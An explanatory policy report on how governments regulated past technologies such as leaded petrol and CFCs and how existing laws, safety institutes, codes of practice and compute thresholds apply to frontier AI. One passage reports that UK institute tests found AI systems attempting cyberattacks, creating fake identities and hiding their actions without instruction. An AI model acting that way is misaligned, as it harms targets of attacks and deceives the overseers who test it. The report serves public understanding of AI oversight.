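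In 1990, five days before the main vote, a London hospital announced the first pregnancies from embryos that doctors had tested to avoid a genetic disease. Theodosiou and Johnson (2011), in *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD*, argue that the political threat to their research had pushed scientists to develop the test, because they needed to prove that their work was useful. If Parliament had acted sooner, it would probably have banned the research that produced the test.

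### Taking the lead out of petrol

Leaded petrol shows that governments can remove a technology even after almost everyone depends on it. Oil companies began adding lead in the early 1920s to stop engines knocking. Workers at a New Jersey refinery soon fell ill, and five died, according to the review *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*. In April 1925 Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, warned that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens". *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* (Mielke, 2018) notes that his prediction had come true by 1950.

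The federal government first limited lead in gasoline on health grounds in 1973. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation...*, describe how they drafted the rule as new employees of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). For decades the lead industry had paid for most research on lead and health, and it could stop scientists from publishing their findings. Other departments opposed the rule, and the health department told a senator that there was no firm evidence of harm to the general public. The EPA went ahead because it read the Clean Air Act as allowing precautions without irrefutable proof. A panel of judges threw out the rule in January 1975, but the full court restored it in March 1976.

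Before 1970, no federal agency had a clear mandate to protect people from environmental hazards. Once the EPA had one, it took about six years to get a binding limit through the courts, which nobody had managed in the 45 years before the mandate. Bridbord and Hanson are not neutral about their own rule, but the dates support their view that the new mandate made the difference.

EPA (1985) announced a further cut of 90%, and the Federal Register (1996) records a complete ban for motor vehicles from January 1996. Other countries took longer. In 2002, when a United Nations campaign began, 117 countries still used leaded petrol. The last of them, Algeria, stopped in July 2021 (UNEP, *Era of leaded petrol over, eliminating a major threat*, 2021), 96 years after Henderson's warning.

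Drivers had a good substitute in unleaded petrol. New cars needed it, because lead ruined the catalytic converters that manufacturers were fitting to meet other pollution limits. Mielke treats the converters as the real reason for removing lead. Bridbord and Hanson reply, in effect, that converters did nothing about older cars, and that engineers might have invented one that tolerated lead. Both causes probably mattered. The government also had to control only refineries, not millions of drivers. The oil and lead industries had warned that as many as 50 refineries might close, but only one small, old refinery closed, supposedly because of the rule.

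Officials could also measure the results. The share of young American children with high levels of lead in their blood fell by 98% between the late 1970s and about 2000. The use of leaded petrol was always reversible by the usual test, which is whether a motivated group could undo it. But the lead permanently damaged children's brains, and much of it is still in city soil.

Governments dealt more quickly with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in that layer over Antarctica. Governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and it took effect in 1989. Rich countries had stopped nearly all production by 1996, and poorer ones by 2010. Fairly few chemical companies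 made CFCs, and the largest could profit from selling replacements. Some of those replacements were powerful greenhouse gases, so governments later had to restrict them too.

### Which conditions went with timely action?

| Technology | From first credible warning to effective rule | Who held the expertise | Who had to comply | How visible was the harm? | Did a disaster come first? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
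| Factory work, Britain | 1784 to 1833 (49 years) | Mill owners, some doctors | About 4,000 mills | Visible but accepted as normal | No |
| Steamboats, US | 1824 to 1852 (28 years) | Almost nobody at first | Many small groups of owners | Very | Yes, repeatedly |
| Social media | Start disputed; broad laws in 2022–23 | The platforms | A few large companies, many small ones | Disputed | No single one |
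| Atomic energy, US | 1945 to 1946 (1 year) | The government | The government's own programme | Very | Yes, the bombing of Japan |
| Recombinant DNA, US | 1973 to 1976 (3 years) | University scientists | Laboratories, mostly with NIH money | Hypothetical | No |
| Embryo research, Britain | 1978 to 1990 (12 years) | Scientists and doctors | Specialist clinics and laboratories | Mainly a moral dispute | No |
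| Leaded petrol, US | 1925 to 1976 (51 years); banned after 71 | Mostly the industry | Refineries | Hidden without blood tests | Yes, workers' deaths |
| CFCs, worldwide | 1974 to 1989 (15 years); rich countries' phase-out after 22 | University and government scientists, producers | A fairly small number of producers | Invisible but measurable | No, but the ozone hole appeared |

New technologies were sometimes regulated without a disaster, and disasters didn't always lead to prompt or effective laws. Recombinant DNA research had rules although it hadn't caused a disaster. Congress passed a steamboat law only after 14 years of explosions, and that law didn't work. Disasters put pressure on officials to act, but this helps only if they know what to do.

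Having few companies to control didn't guarantee speed either. Leaded petrol came from a concentrated industry, yet it took longer to regulate than thousands of cotton mills. A few rich companies are easy to inspect, but they can also fund the science and fight in court. The early cases had a public body with both independent advice and a way to make people comply, which leaded petrol lacked until 1970. The government owned the atomic programme, and American geneticists needed NIH's money.

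Eight famous cases, chosen by hand, can't establish this firmly, and a different list might suggest other conditions. The lengths of time also depend on when one starts counting. The British embryo law took more than 20 years if the count starts when scientists first fertilised a human egg in the laboratory, in the late 1960s. The count for atomic bombs could start by 1939, when physicists were already discussing them. Hindsight also makes it easier to decide which warnings were credible. Henderson looks far-sighted because he was right, and few people remember the warnings that proved wrong.

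### Is AI more like petrol or like factories?

Frontier AI, like leaded petrol, comes from a small number of producers. Few companies can afford to train the models, and those that do depend on advanced chips from a small group of suppliers. A government could regulate those companies without inspecting every office that uses a chatbot, much as the EPA regulated refineries without stopping drivers. But private companies also hold most of the expertise and have a great deal of money at stake, as the lead industry did when it resisted regulation for 50 years. When Berg's scientists paused their work, they gave up some of their own research time, whereas an AI company that pauses may lose customers to a rival.

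AI use is closer to factory work. Employers, schools and hospitals apply AI to thousands of tasks, and much of the harm, such as a loss of skills, would be gradual and easy to accept as normal. A few inspectors would face the same impossible workload as the four appointed under Britain's Factory Act of 1833.

AI models can be copied, a problem that regulators of steamboats and refineries never faced. When the United States banned leaded petrol, refineries could stop making it, and the fuel already sold soon ran out. Published model weights can still be copied and used after their developer stops distributing them. If only the developer holds a model, withdrawing it is much easier than removing lead from petrol was, because customers can usually go back to an earlier model.

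None of these technologies could speed up its own development, either. Leaded petrol didn't help chemists invent a stronger additive, and the basic design of steamboat engines had settled by the end of the 1830s. Congress got its first steamboat law wrong, but when it passed a second one 14 years later, in 1852, the machine was much the same. The pressure test it chose then made sense because boilers would keep failing in the same ways. Regulators can't count on frontier models to do the same, particularly if the models are already helping to design their successors.

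## Can governments act on AI without waiting for new laws?

Governments regulated earlier technologies fastest when they already had some power over the people involved, and they have some power over AI companies. These companies sell to the public, handle personal data and supply banks, all activities that the law already covered before ChatGPT existed. Officials who can use one of those laws don't have to wait years for a new one.

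### Which existing laws apply to AI?

Consumer protection law bans businesses from deceiving their customers or treating them unfairly, whatever they sell. If a company advertises a chatbot as safe for children when it isn't, the attorney general of an American state (its chief lawyer) can sue, much as if the company had mislabelled a medicine.

Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by their defective products, often even if they took reasonable care. The injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Lawyers have long argued over whether software is a product. The EU settled this in a 2024 directive that expressly includes software, but the directive covers only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. American judges are deciding case by case. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida treated a chatbot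 app made by Character.AI as a product and let a mother's claims over her son's suicide go ahead.

Data protection law limits what companies can do with information about people. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis, such as consent, to use anyone's personal data. Language models learn from text full of facts about real people, so their developers have to comply.

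Financial supervisors have power over firms that use AI but over few that develop it. A bank needs a licence, and its supervisor can examine how it manages its risks, including those from hackers and software it buys. The supervisor doesn't need a legal definition of AI to ask how quickly a bank installs security updates.

Existing laws work at very different speeds. A bank supervisor can call a meeting the same day, and a data protection authority can issue an urgent order within days, but a liability suit may take years.

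### Italy blocks ChatGPT

The best-known urgent order came from Italy. On 20 March 2023, a data breach let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, when ChatGPT was four months old, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy (Liguori and Foco, 2023, *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*). According to DataGuidance's *Italy*, the Garante used a GDPR power to limit data processing temporarily and cited violations of five articles, including the rules on legal basis, informing people and children's data.

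On 12 April the Garante published its conditions for lifting the block, listed in Garante's *ChatGPT*. OpenAI had several deadlines:

- By 30 April, it had to explain how it used personal data and make new users declare that they were over 18. It also had to let people correct or delete false statements about them, and let them object to the use of their data for training. It could no longer claim that its contract with users justified training on their data.
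- By 15 May, it had to run an information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet.
- By 31 May, it had to submit a plan for checking ages. The system had to be working by 30 September and keep out children under 13, as well as teenagers without a parent's consent.

The Garante let ChatGPT return on 28 April, 29 days after the order. By then, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2023), OpenAI had published a page explaining to both users and non-users what personal data it used for training.

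The Italian case is good evidence that an old law can change a new AI product within weeks. The order worked because OpenAI wanted its Italian users back and could regain them by making fairly easy changes. But the Garante could act only because personal data was involved. If it had worried that ChatGPT would help people write malicious software, it would have needed a different law.

The urgent order got results in four weeks, but the full investigation ended after three years without a penalty. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, the first GDPR fine over generative AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). A Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports. PPC Land explains that the court decided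 Italy had no right to judge the company; it did not find OpenAI innocent.

### Eight states sue OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI under state consumer protection laws, each in their own state's courts, according to Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026). All but Arizona's are Republicans, although Republican leaders in Washington would rather let AI companies police themselves.

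The states say OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and spend more time with it (Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) summarises the filings). They allege that ChatGPT reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence, while OpenAI told the public it was safe. OpenAI replies that its protections for young people are better than those of many other AI products. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger safeguards and parental controls. Lawsuits may have encouraged the launch, since Florida had sued in June and private plaintiffs have filed dozens of cases, but OpenAI might have launched it anyway.

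The states haven't proved any of this yet. Deception is probably easier to prove, because it depends on what OpenAI told the public and what it knew at the time, and company records can show both. Many state laws also let an attorney general seek penalties without proving that a false claim injured a particular customer. Proving that ChatGPT caused a suicide or an attack will be harder, because the person may have been ill or violent before using it. OpenAI may also argue that a chatbot's answers are protected speech.

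A similar campaign against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, suggests how long this could take. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that 42 attorneys general took part in litigation against Meta in 2023. Meta has now agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety, according to Levy (2026) in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. At the same pace, the OpenAI cases would end in about 2029. A settlement of that size would make every chatbot company more careful with children, but too late for teenagers who use ChatGPT now.

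### AI institutes without a statute

Governments can also use existing powers to hire people. In November 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced an AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) to test advanced models. The government set it up inside a ministry, so Parliament did not have to pass a law. By February 2024 the institute had hired 23 researchers and begun testing models before their release.

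The institute now has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. Eastern Eye reports that the institute tests models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and that recent tests found AI systems attempting cyberattacks, creating fake identities and hiding their actions without being told to. Most governments lack people who can run such tests, so it is encouraging that Britain hired them within months.

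The American counterpart has had less money and less stability. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. In 2025 the Commerce Department turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was to study "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and biological weapons, and to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. In September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence*. The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though it still tests ordinary commercial AI.

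The US centre for AI safety, CAISI, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). By August Congress was asking why the centre had stopped publishing its safety reports. In November two former officials said that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics will affect the centre's findings, while others think the White House connection could bring it more influence and money.

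The centre has still done useful work. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it versions with their safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can see what a model could do if a criminal got around them.

Neither institute can force a developer to hand over a model, delay a release or fix a problem. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the American centre's mandate as establishing "voluntary agreements" with companies. Testers don't need an agreement if a developer publishes its model's weights. The centre has assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, but only after its weights were released in June 2026 and could no longer be withdrawn.

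The institutes' budgets also limit what they can find. In July the British institute warned that lower-budget tests can make a model look less dangerous than it is, because models often do better when testers let them use more computation (MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026)). A centre with $10 million a year can't afford many tests that use a lot of computation.

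### How governments responded to Claude Mythos

Officials had to use existing powers in April 2026, when Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for a general release. On 7 April it gave the model to a limited group of companies and other organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic feared the model would make large-scale cyberattacks more likely.

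Anthropic had briefed senior American officials before the announcement, including some at the national cybersecurity agency. The company and the government were on bad terms. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had then tried to declare the company a supply chain risk, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. A judge had blocked the designation while the case continued.

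| Date in 2026 | Days after announcement | Who acted | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 April | 0 | US Treasury and Federal Reserve | Warned the heads of large banks |
| 14–16 April | 7–9 | Central bankers and finance ministers | Discussed the risk at international meetings |
| 5 May | 28 | US AI centre | Announced testing agreements with three more developers |
| 2 June | 56 | US president | Signed an order on voluntary testing |
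| 12 June | 66 | US government | Restricted access to two newer Anthropic models |
| 25 June | 79 | House Science Committee | Approved a bill to put the AI centre into law |
| 30 June | 84 | US Commerce Department | Lifted the restrictions |
| 29 September | 175 | US president and AI companies | Signed a voluntary accord |
| 5 October | 181 | White House | Put the intelligence director in charge of an AI task force |

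Financial officials acted fastest. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met Wall Street leaders on the day of the announcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Many of the leaders were already in Washington for another meeting, which helped. Kevin Hassett, a White House adviser, later confirmed that Bessent and Powell had discussed the risks with them (Claims Journal, *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say*, 2026). The officials only gave a warning, but banks tend to listen to their supervisors.

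Other countries could do less. Longport reports that Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said the consequences would be unimaginable if Mythos fell into the wrong hands. Bloomberg Government's *Mythos AI Sparks Fear and Confusion Among Global Finance Elite* (2026) reports that policymakers at the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank had "far more questions than answers" about the model.

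The American AI centre's new agreements were with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The White House took longer, partly because its people disagreed. It abruptly cancelled one executive order before Trump signed another on 2 June. Some officials wanted mandatory testing, but David Sacks, a former White House adviser, secured a voluntary scheme and a shorter testing period of 30 days, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). The order also set up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies can share information about software flaws. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the order is expressly not intended to make developers get a licence or permission before releasing a model.

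Ten days later the government went much further. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a restricted group. On 12 June the government issued an export control directive requiring it to suspend access for foreign nationals, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). Presumably it had no reliable way to check every customer's nationality. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions 18 days later, after reviewing the national security concerns (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and customers began to regain access on 1 July.

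Congress has not given any agency a general power to block a dangerous frontier model, but export controls had almost that effect within three days of the release. They are a crude substitute because the directive treated a French nurse and a Belarusian hacker alike, and if Anthropic had been able to separate its customers by nationality, it would not have covered an American criminal.

The House committee's bill would also authorise funding for the AI centre (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). In the September accord, the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". The new task force has 120 days to report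 on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, 2026), so its report is due around February 2027, ten months after Anthropic's announcement.

### Was Mythos as dangerous as Anthropic claimed?

The bankers' meeting took place before most outsiders could check Anthropic's claims. Britain's AI Security Institute then published its own tests in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The tests required models to break into computer systems and retrieve hidden text. Before April 2025 no model could complete an expert-level task of this kind, but Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

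A harder test simulated an attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. The network had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected company. The model got stuck on a second simulation, which involved an industrial system. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that a newer version later completed both simulations.

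Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026) reviewed all the public evidence and separated two skills that Anthropic had claimed together. One is exploiting a known flaw, for instance to take over a computer. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of this skill, and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months.

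The other skill is finding flaws, and here the improvement is less clear. Serious flaws reported by 21 notable organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of Mythos, so people may have found more flaws mainly because they were looking much harder. In curl, heavily checked software that transfers data between computers, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools.

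Epoch still concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype. Governments were right not to wait for its review, because meeting with banks does little harm if the warning turns out to be exaggerated. Taking a model away from every customer does far more, but by the time the government did that, it had the British results as well as Anthropic's word.

### Who decided which organisations got the model?

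Anthropic, not a government, chose which organisations got access. The launch partners listed in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase, the only bank among them. More than 40 other organisations also got access.

It was sensible to start with companies whose software billions of people use, but this left gaps. In June Anthropic acknowledged that the first group had not represented power, water and healthcare well, and it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026)). Partners had by then found over 10,000 serious flaws. Hospitals and water companies benefit when Microsoft fixes its products, but many also run specialised software from other companies, most of which had to wait eight weeks. That delay matters because Anthropic expected many other developers to have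 similar models within six to 12 months.

A government might have made worse choices or taken longer. But a water company that thought it belonged in the first group had no public body to appeal to, and voters had no say in how Anthropic weighed the safety of American banks against that of foreign hospitals.

### The limits of existing powers

Most enforcement of general law comes after someone has been hurt, as in the states' suits against OpenAI. Compensation and fines can deter other companies, but they work badly against harm too large for any company to pay for. Italy's order and the export directive were preventive, but each relied on a law that happened to apply, one on personal data and the other on exports. A model that helped Americans make weapons at home might fall under neither law.

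Voluntary testing lasts only as long as both sides want it. A developer that dislikes an institute's findings can refuse to share its next model, and it has more reason to refuse when the findings are worse. The government can also change the terms. When the Trump administration gave the American centre a new mandate, the centre renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026)).

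Executive orders are just as easy to undo. In October 2023, President Biden signed an order that imposed testing and reporting requirements on AI developers. Trump revoked it in January 2025, the law firm Linklaters notes. The next president could revoke Trump's June order on the first day in office, whereas a statute would be much harder to repeal.

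## Can rules and regulators be made to adapt faster?

A statute is harder to cancel than an executive order, but it may stay in force long after the technology it was written for has gone. Adaptive regulation is meant to avoid this by letting officials revise rules on a schedule, when a preset trigger is met, or in response to new evidence, without a new statute. Most designs gain speed by handing decisions to unelected people, and some of the promised revisions never happen.

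### A short law with a long code

Legislators can put a general duty in a statute and leave the detail to a document that is easier to change, as the EU did for general-purpose AI. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it says little about how. The detail is in a Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote in about ten months with comments from around a thousand companies, researchers and campaigners. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* notes that the Code was due in May 2025. It arrived in July, about three weeks before the duties began.

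The duties are binding, but following the Code is voluntary. A developer that signs the Code can show that it complies with the Act by following it, and the European Commission says in its *General FAQ* that it will focus on checking that signatories do so. A developer that doesn't sign must show compliance another way. By July 2026, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had not signed.

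Ten months is quick by EU standards, and the Commission could have the Code rewritten without reopening the Act. The drawback is legal uncertainty. Commitment 8 of the Code, for example, requires developers to decide who is responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking serious risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal study on how to interpret this commitment, came out in October 2026, more than a year after the Code appeared, so companies that signed in 2025 had to guess what the commitment meant.

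Industry may also have too much influence over a code that few outsiders understand. In 2025 campaign groups complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, that consultancies helping the Commission draft it had conflicts of interest (Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). The complaint alone doesn't prove this, but the arrangement invites suspicion because anyone who knows enough about frontier models to help write the rules has probably worked for the companies that make them.

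A flexible code still needs people to enforce it. The Commission can fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Soares reports that the Commission's AI Office has 145 staff, of whom 38 work on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, but hiring them depends on the 2027 budget.

### Standards that took longer than the law

For high-risk AI, the EU left the details to technical standards. If a company follows an official "harmonised" standard, regulators assume it has met the corresponding duty unless someone shows otherwise (a "presumption of conformity"). The European Parliament's *AI Act* points out that the Code of Practice doesn't give developers this presumption, and the Commission hasn't yet asked anyone to write standards for general-purpose models.

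In May 2023 the Commission asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the standards by April 2025, but they missed that deadline. The Parliament's researchers say they missed a second one in August 2025, though a presentation from the standards committee, Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), dates it to August 2026. The first harmonised standard, on how companies should manage the quality of their AI systems, took legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The rest were still unfinished that month, which makes them late by either date.

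The time from the request to the first standard is almost 41 months, longer than the 39 months the AI Act itself took, so handing the detail to experts saved no time. The committee's participants come from more than 20 countries and have to reach consensus, and many had never written a standard before. A small group of experts wrote the Code of Practice, which probably explains most of the difference in time.

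In October 2025 the standards bodies tried to speed up. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a small drafting group that would finish the six most delayed drafts. If a draft did well in public consultation, the drafters could skip the final vote and deal with the comments in the next version. This is a sensible way to get a usable standard sooner, but critics' comments may go unaddressed if there is no next version.

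It also makes an existing problem worse, because the standards settle questions that aren't technical, such as how much risk to health or fundamental rights is acceptable. According to the EU's highest court, harmonised standards form part of EU law (European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). Yet the committee doesn't publish its minutes or its list of members, whereas any citizen could have looked up who voted for the same rules if Parliament had written them. The Commission told the complainant that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce, though it also said that unusually many of the experts came from civil society. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman asked for more openness (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)).

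### Thresholds that officials can move

The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, or ten trillion trillion steps of arithmetic, and its developer then has to do extra safety work. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training.

Developers can work out in advance which side of the line a model will fall on. For an ordinary language model, the training computation is roughly

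C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the learned numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold. With 17 trillion tokens it would need 1.02 × 10^25 and be over it. Few other legal tests for AI are as clear before anyone has built the model. They are also clear to a developer that wants to stop at 15 trillion.

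The threshold's main weakness is that it leaves out inference, the computation a model uses while working on an answer, for instance to make many attempts and choose the best. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations that uses 10,000 times as much inference as usual and performs like one trained with 10^27. If multiplying inference by k always had the same effect as multiplying training by k^(3/4), as it does in this example, a model trained with a tenth of the EU's threshold would need only about 22 times the usual inference to match one at the threshold.

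Ord doesn't think every small model can do this. Performance often stops improving after a certain amount of inference, and getting past that point takes serious research. He suggests keeping a high threshold for ordinary models and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models trained to use extra inference well. Regulators would then have to judge what counts as such training, so the rule would be less clear.

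Legislators haven't adopted anything like this. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold rules and finds that training computation triggers all of them and inference triggers none. It also lists other ways to stay under a threshold that Pistillo and Villalobos identified, such as fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of existing ones. Regulators mostly have to trust the figures companies report, since no government has an independent technical way to check reported training computation (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026)).

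The Commission can change the 10^25 figure without a new statute, unless the Parliament or the member states object. The Act sets no formula or timetable for changing it, and the figure was unchanged in September 2026, two years after the Act entered into force. One proposal is to raise it to 10^26 and review it periodically. This would exempt models that no longer count as advanced, but also more of the smaller models that become powerful through inference. The Commission can reduce that danger by designating a model below the threshold if its abilities are comparable, for example after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts and first met in the summer of 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

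California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. The review will bring outdated definitions to legislators' attention each year, which most laws don't do, but legislators can ignore the recommendations.

### Duties triggered by what a model can do

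A more direct approach is to attach duties to dangerous abilities. Lawmakers or officials write an "if-then" rule in advance, under which a developer must add certain safeguards before releasing a model that can do a certain thing in a test. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, recommends that stricter access controls, independent review or suspension should start automatically when a model reaches a stated ability or when incidents follow a stated pattern. Officials would review the scheme every three or six months. Such a rule requires no extra safeguards while models stay below the line, and nobody has to predict when they will cross it, so it appeals to people who disagree about how fast AI will advance.

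AI companies have used this design more than governments have. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025, most of which set out what the company will do as its models become more capable. SB 53 and the EU's Code have turned parts of the practice into law, but they largely let each developer choose its own thresholds, so a company can choose one that it doesn't expect to reach soon.

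Even a well-chosen threshold is hard to apply. Suppose a law had imposed extra duties on any model that could complete the British AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network more than half the time. Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the result wouldn't have shown whether the duties applied. Running more attempts would narrow the range but cost more.

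Disagreements about triggers have already arisen. It took almost four months for the public to learn that Anthropic's models might have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. If a legal duty had depended on that threshold, the company and the regulator could have spent those months arguing over whether the duty applied. Capability triggers therefore work best when an outside body does the testing and the rule states what happens if the result is unclear. The safer default is to treat a model as over the threshold until its developer shows otherwise, though this will sometimes hold back a harmless model.

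### Laws that expire

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A review clause only requires somebody to look at the law again. Both are meant to deal with the "sticky" statutes that worry Dickinson and Frazier.

The American record with sunset clauses is discouraging. Congress passed the Patriot Act a few weeks after the September 11 attacks in 2001 and set 16 of its surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. That may have been a considered choice, since Congress had four years to see how the powers worked, but agencies had also come to rely on them.

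Useful laws can expire by accident if they have a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless it is renewed. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from certain lawsuits when they share information about hacking threats. It had support from both parties, yet it lapsed on 30 September 2025 because Congress was deadlocked over the federal budget. Congress revived it about six weeks later, but only for a short period. If a frontier AI law had a sunset clause, senators who wanted the law gone would only have to block its renewal.

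Review clauses avoid that danger but are easy to satisfy without changing anything. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to consider every year whether the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices need amending. The Clean Air Act's five-year reviews did lead to a new ozone limit in 1997, but the rest of the statute no longer fitted the new limit. A review works better when the reviewer can make the change. A reasonable compromise for a rule that restricts AI would be to let an agency relax or tighten it within statutory limits and to keep the existing rule in force until the agency acts.

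### Sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a new product under a regulator's supervision, usually with a limited number of customers and for a limited time. The company gets advice and sometimes relief from particular rules, and the regulator sees how the product works before writing rules for it. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the best-known sandbox in 2016 for financial technology, and by 2020 regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions had copied the idea in some form.

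The best evidence that sandboxes work comes from firms' fundraising. In *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues compared British firms that entered the sandbox with similar firms that had not. Entrants raised about 15% more capital afterwards, and their chance of raising any rose by half. Because firms joined in successive groups, the study could also compare early entrants with firms that joined later. This makes it less likely that the sandbox simply selected firms that would have raised more anyway. Investors seem to have treated acceptance as a sign of quality and to have worried less about regulation.

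The sandbox helped young firms grow, but the study doesn't measure whether customers were safer or whether the regulator wrote better rules sooner, which matters more for the pacing problem. A regulator that wants its sandbox to succeed may also become too sympathetic to the firms in it.

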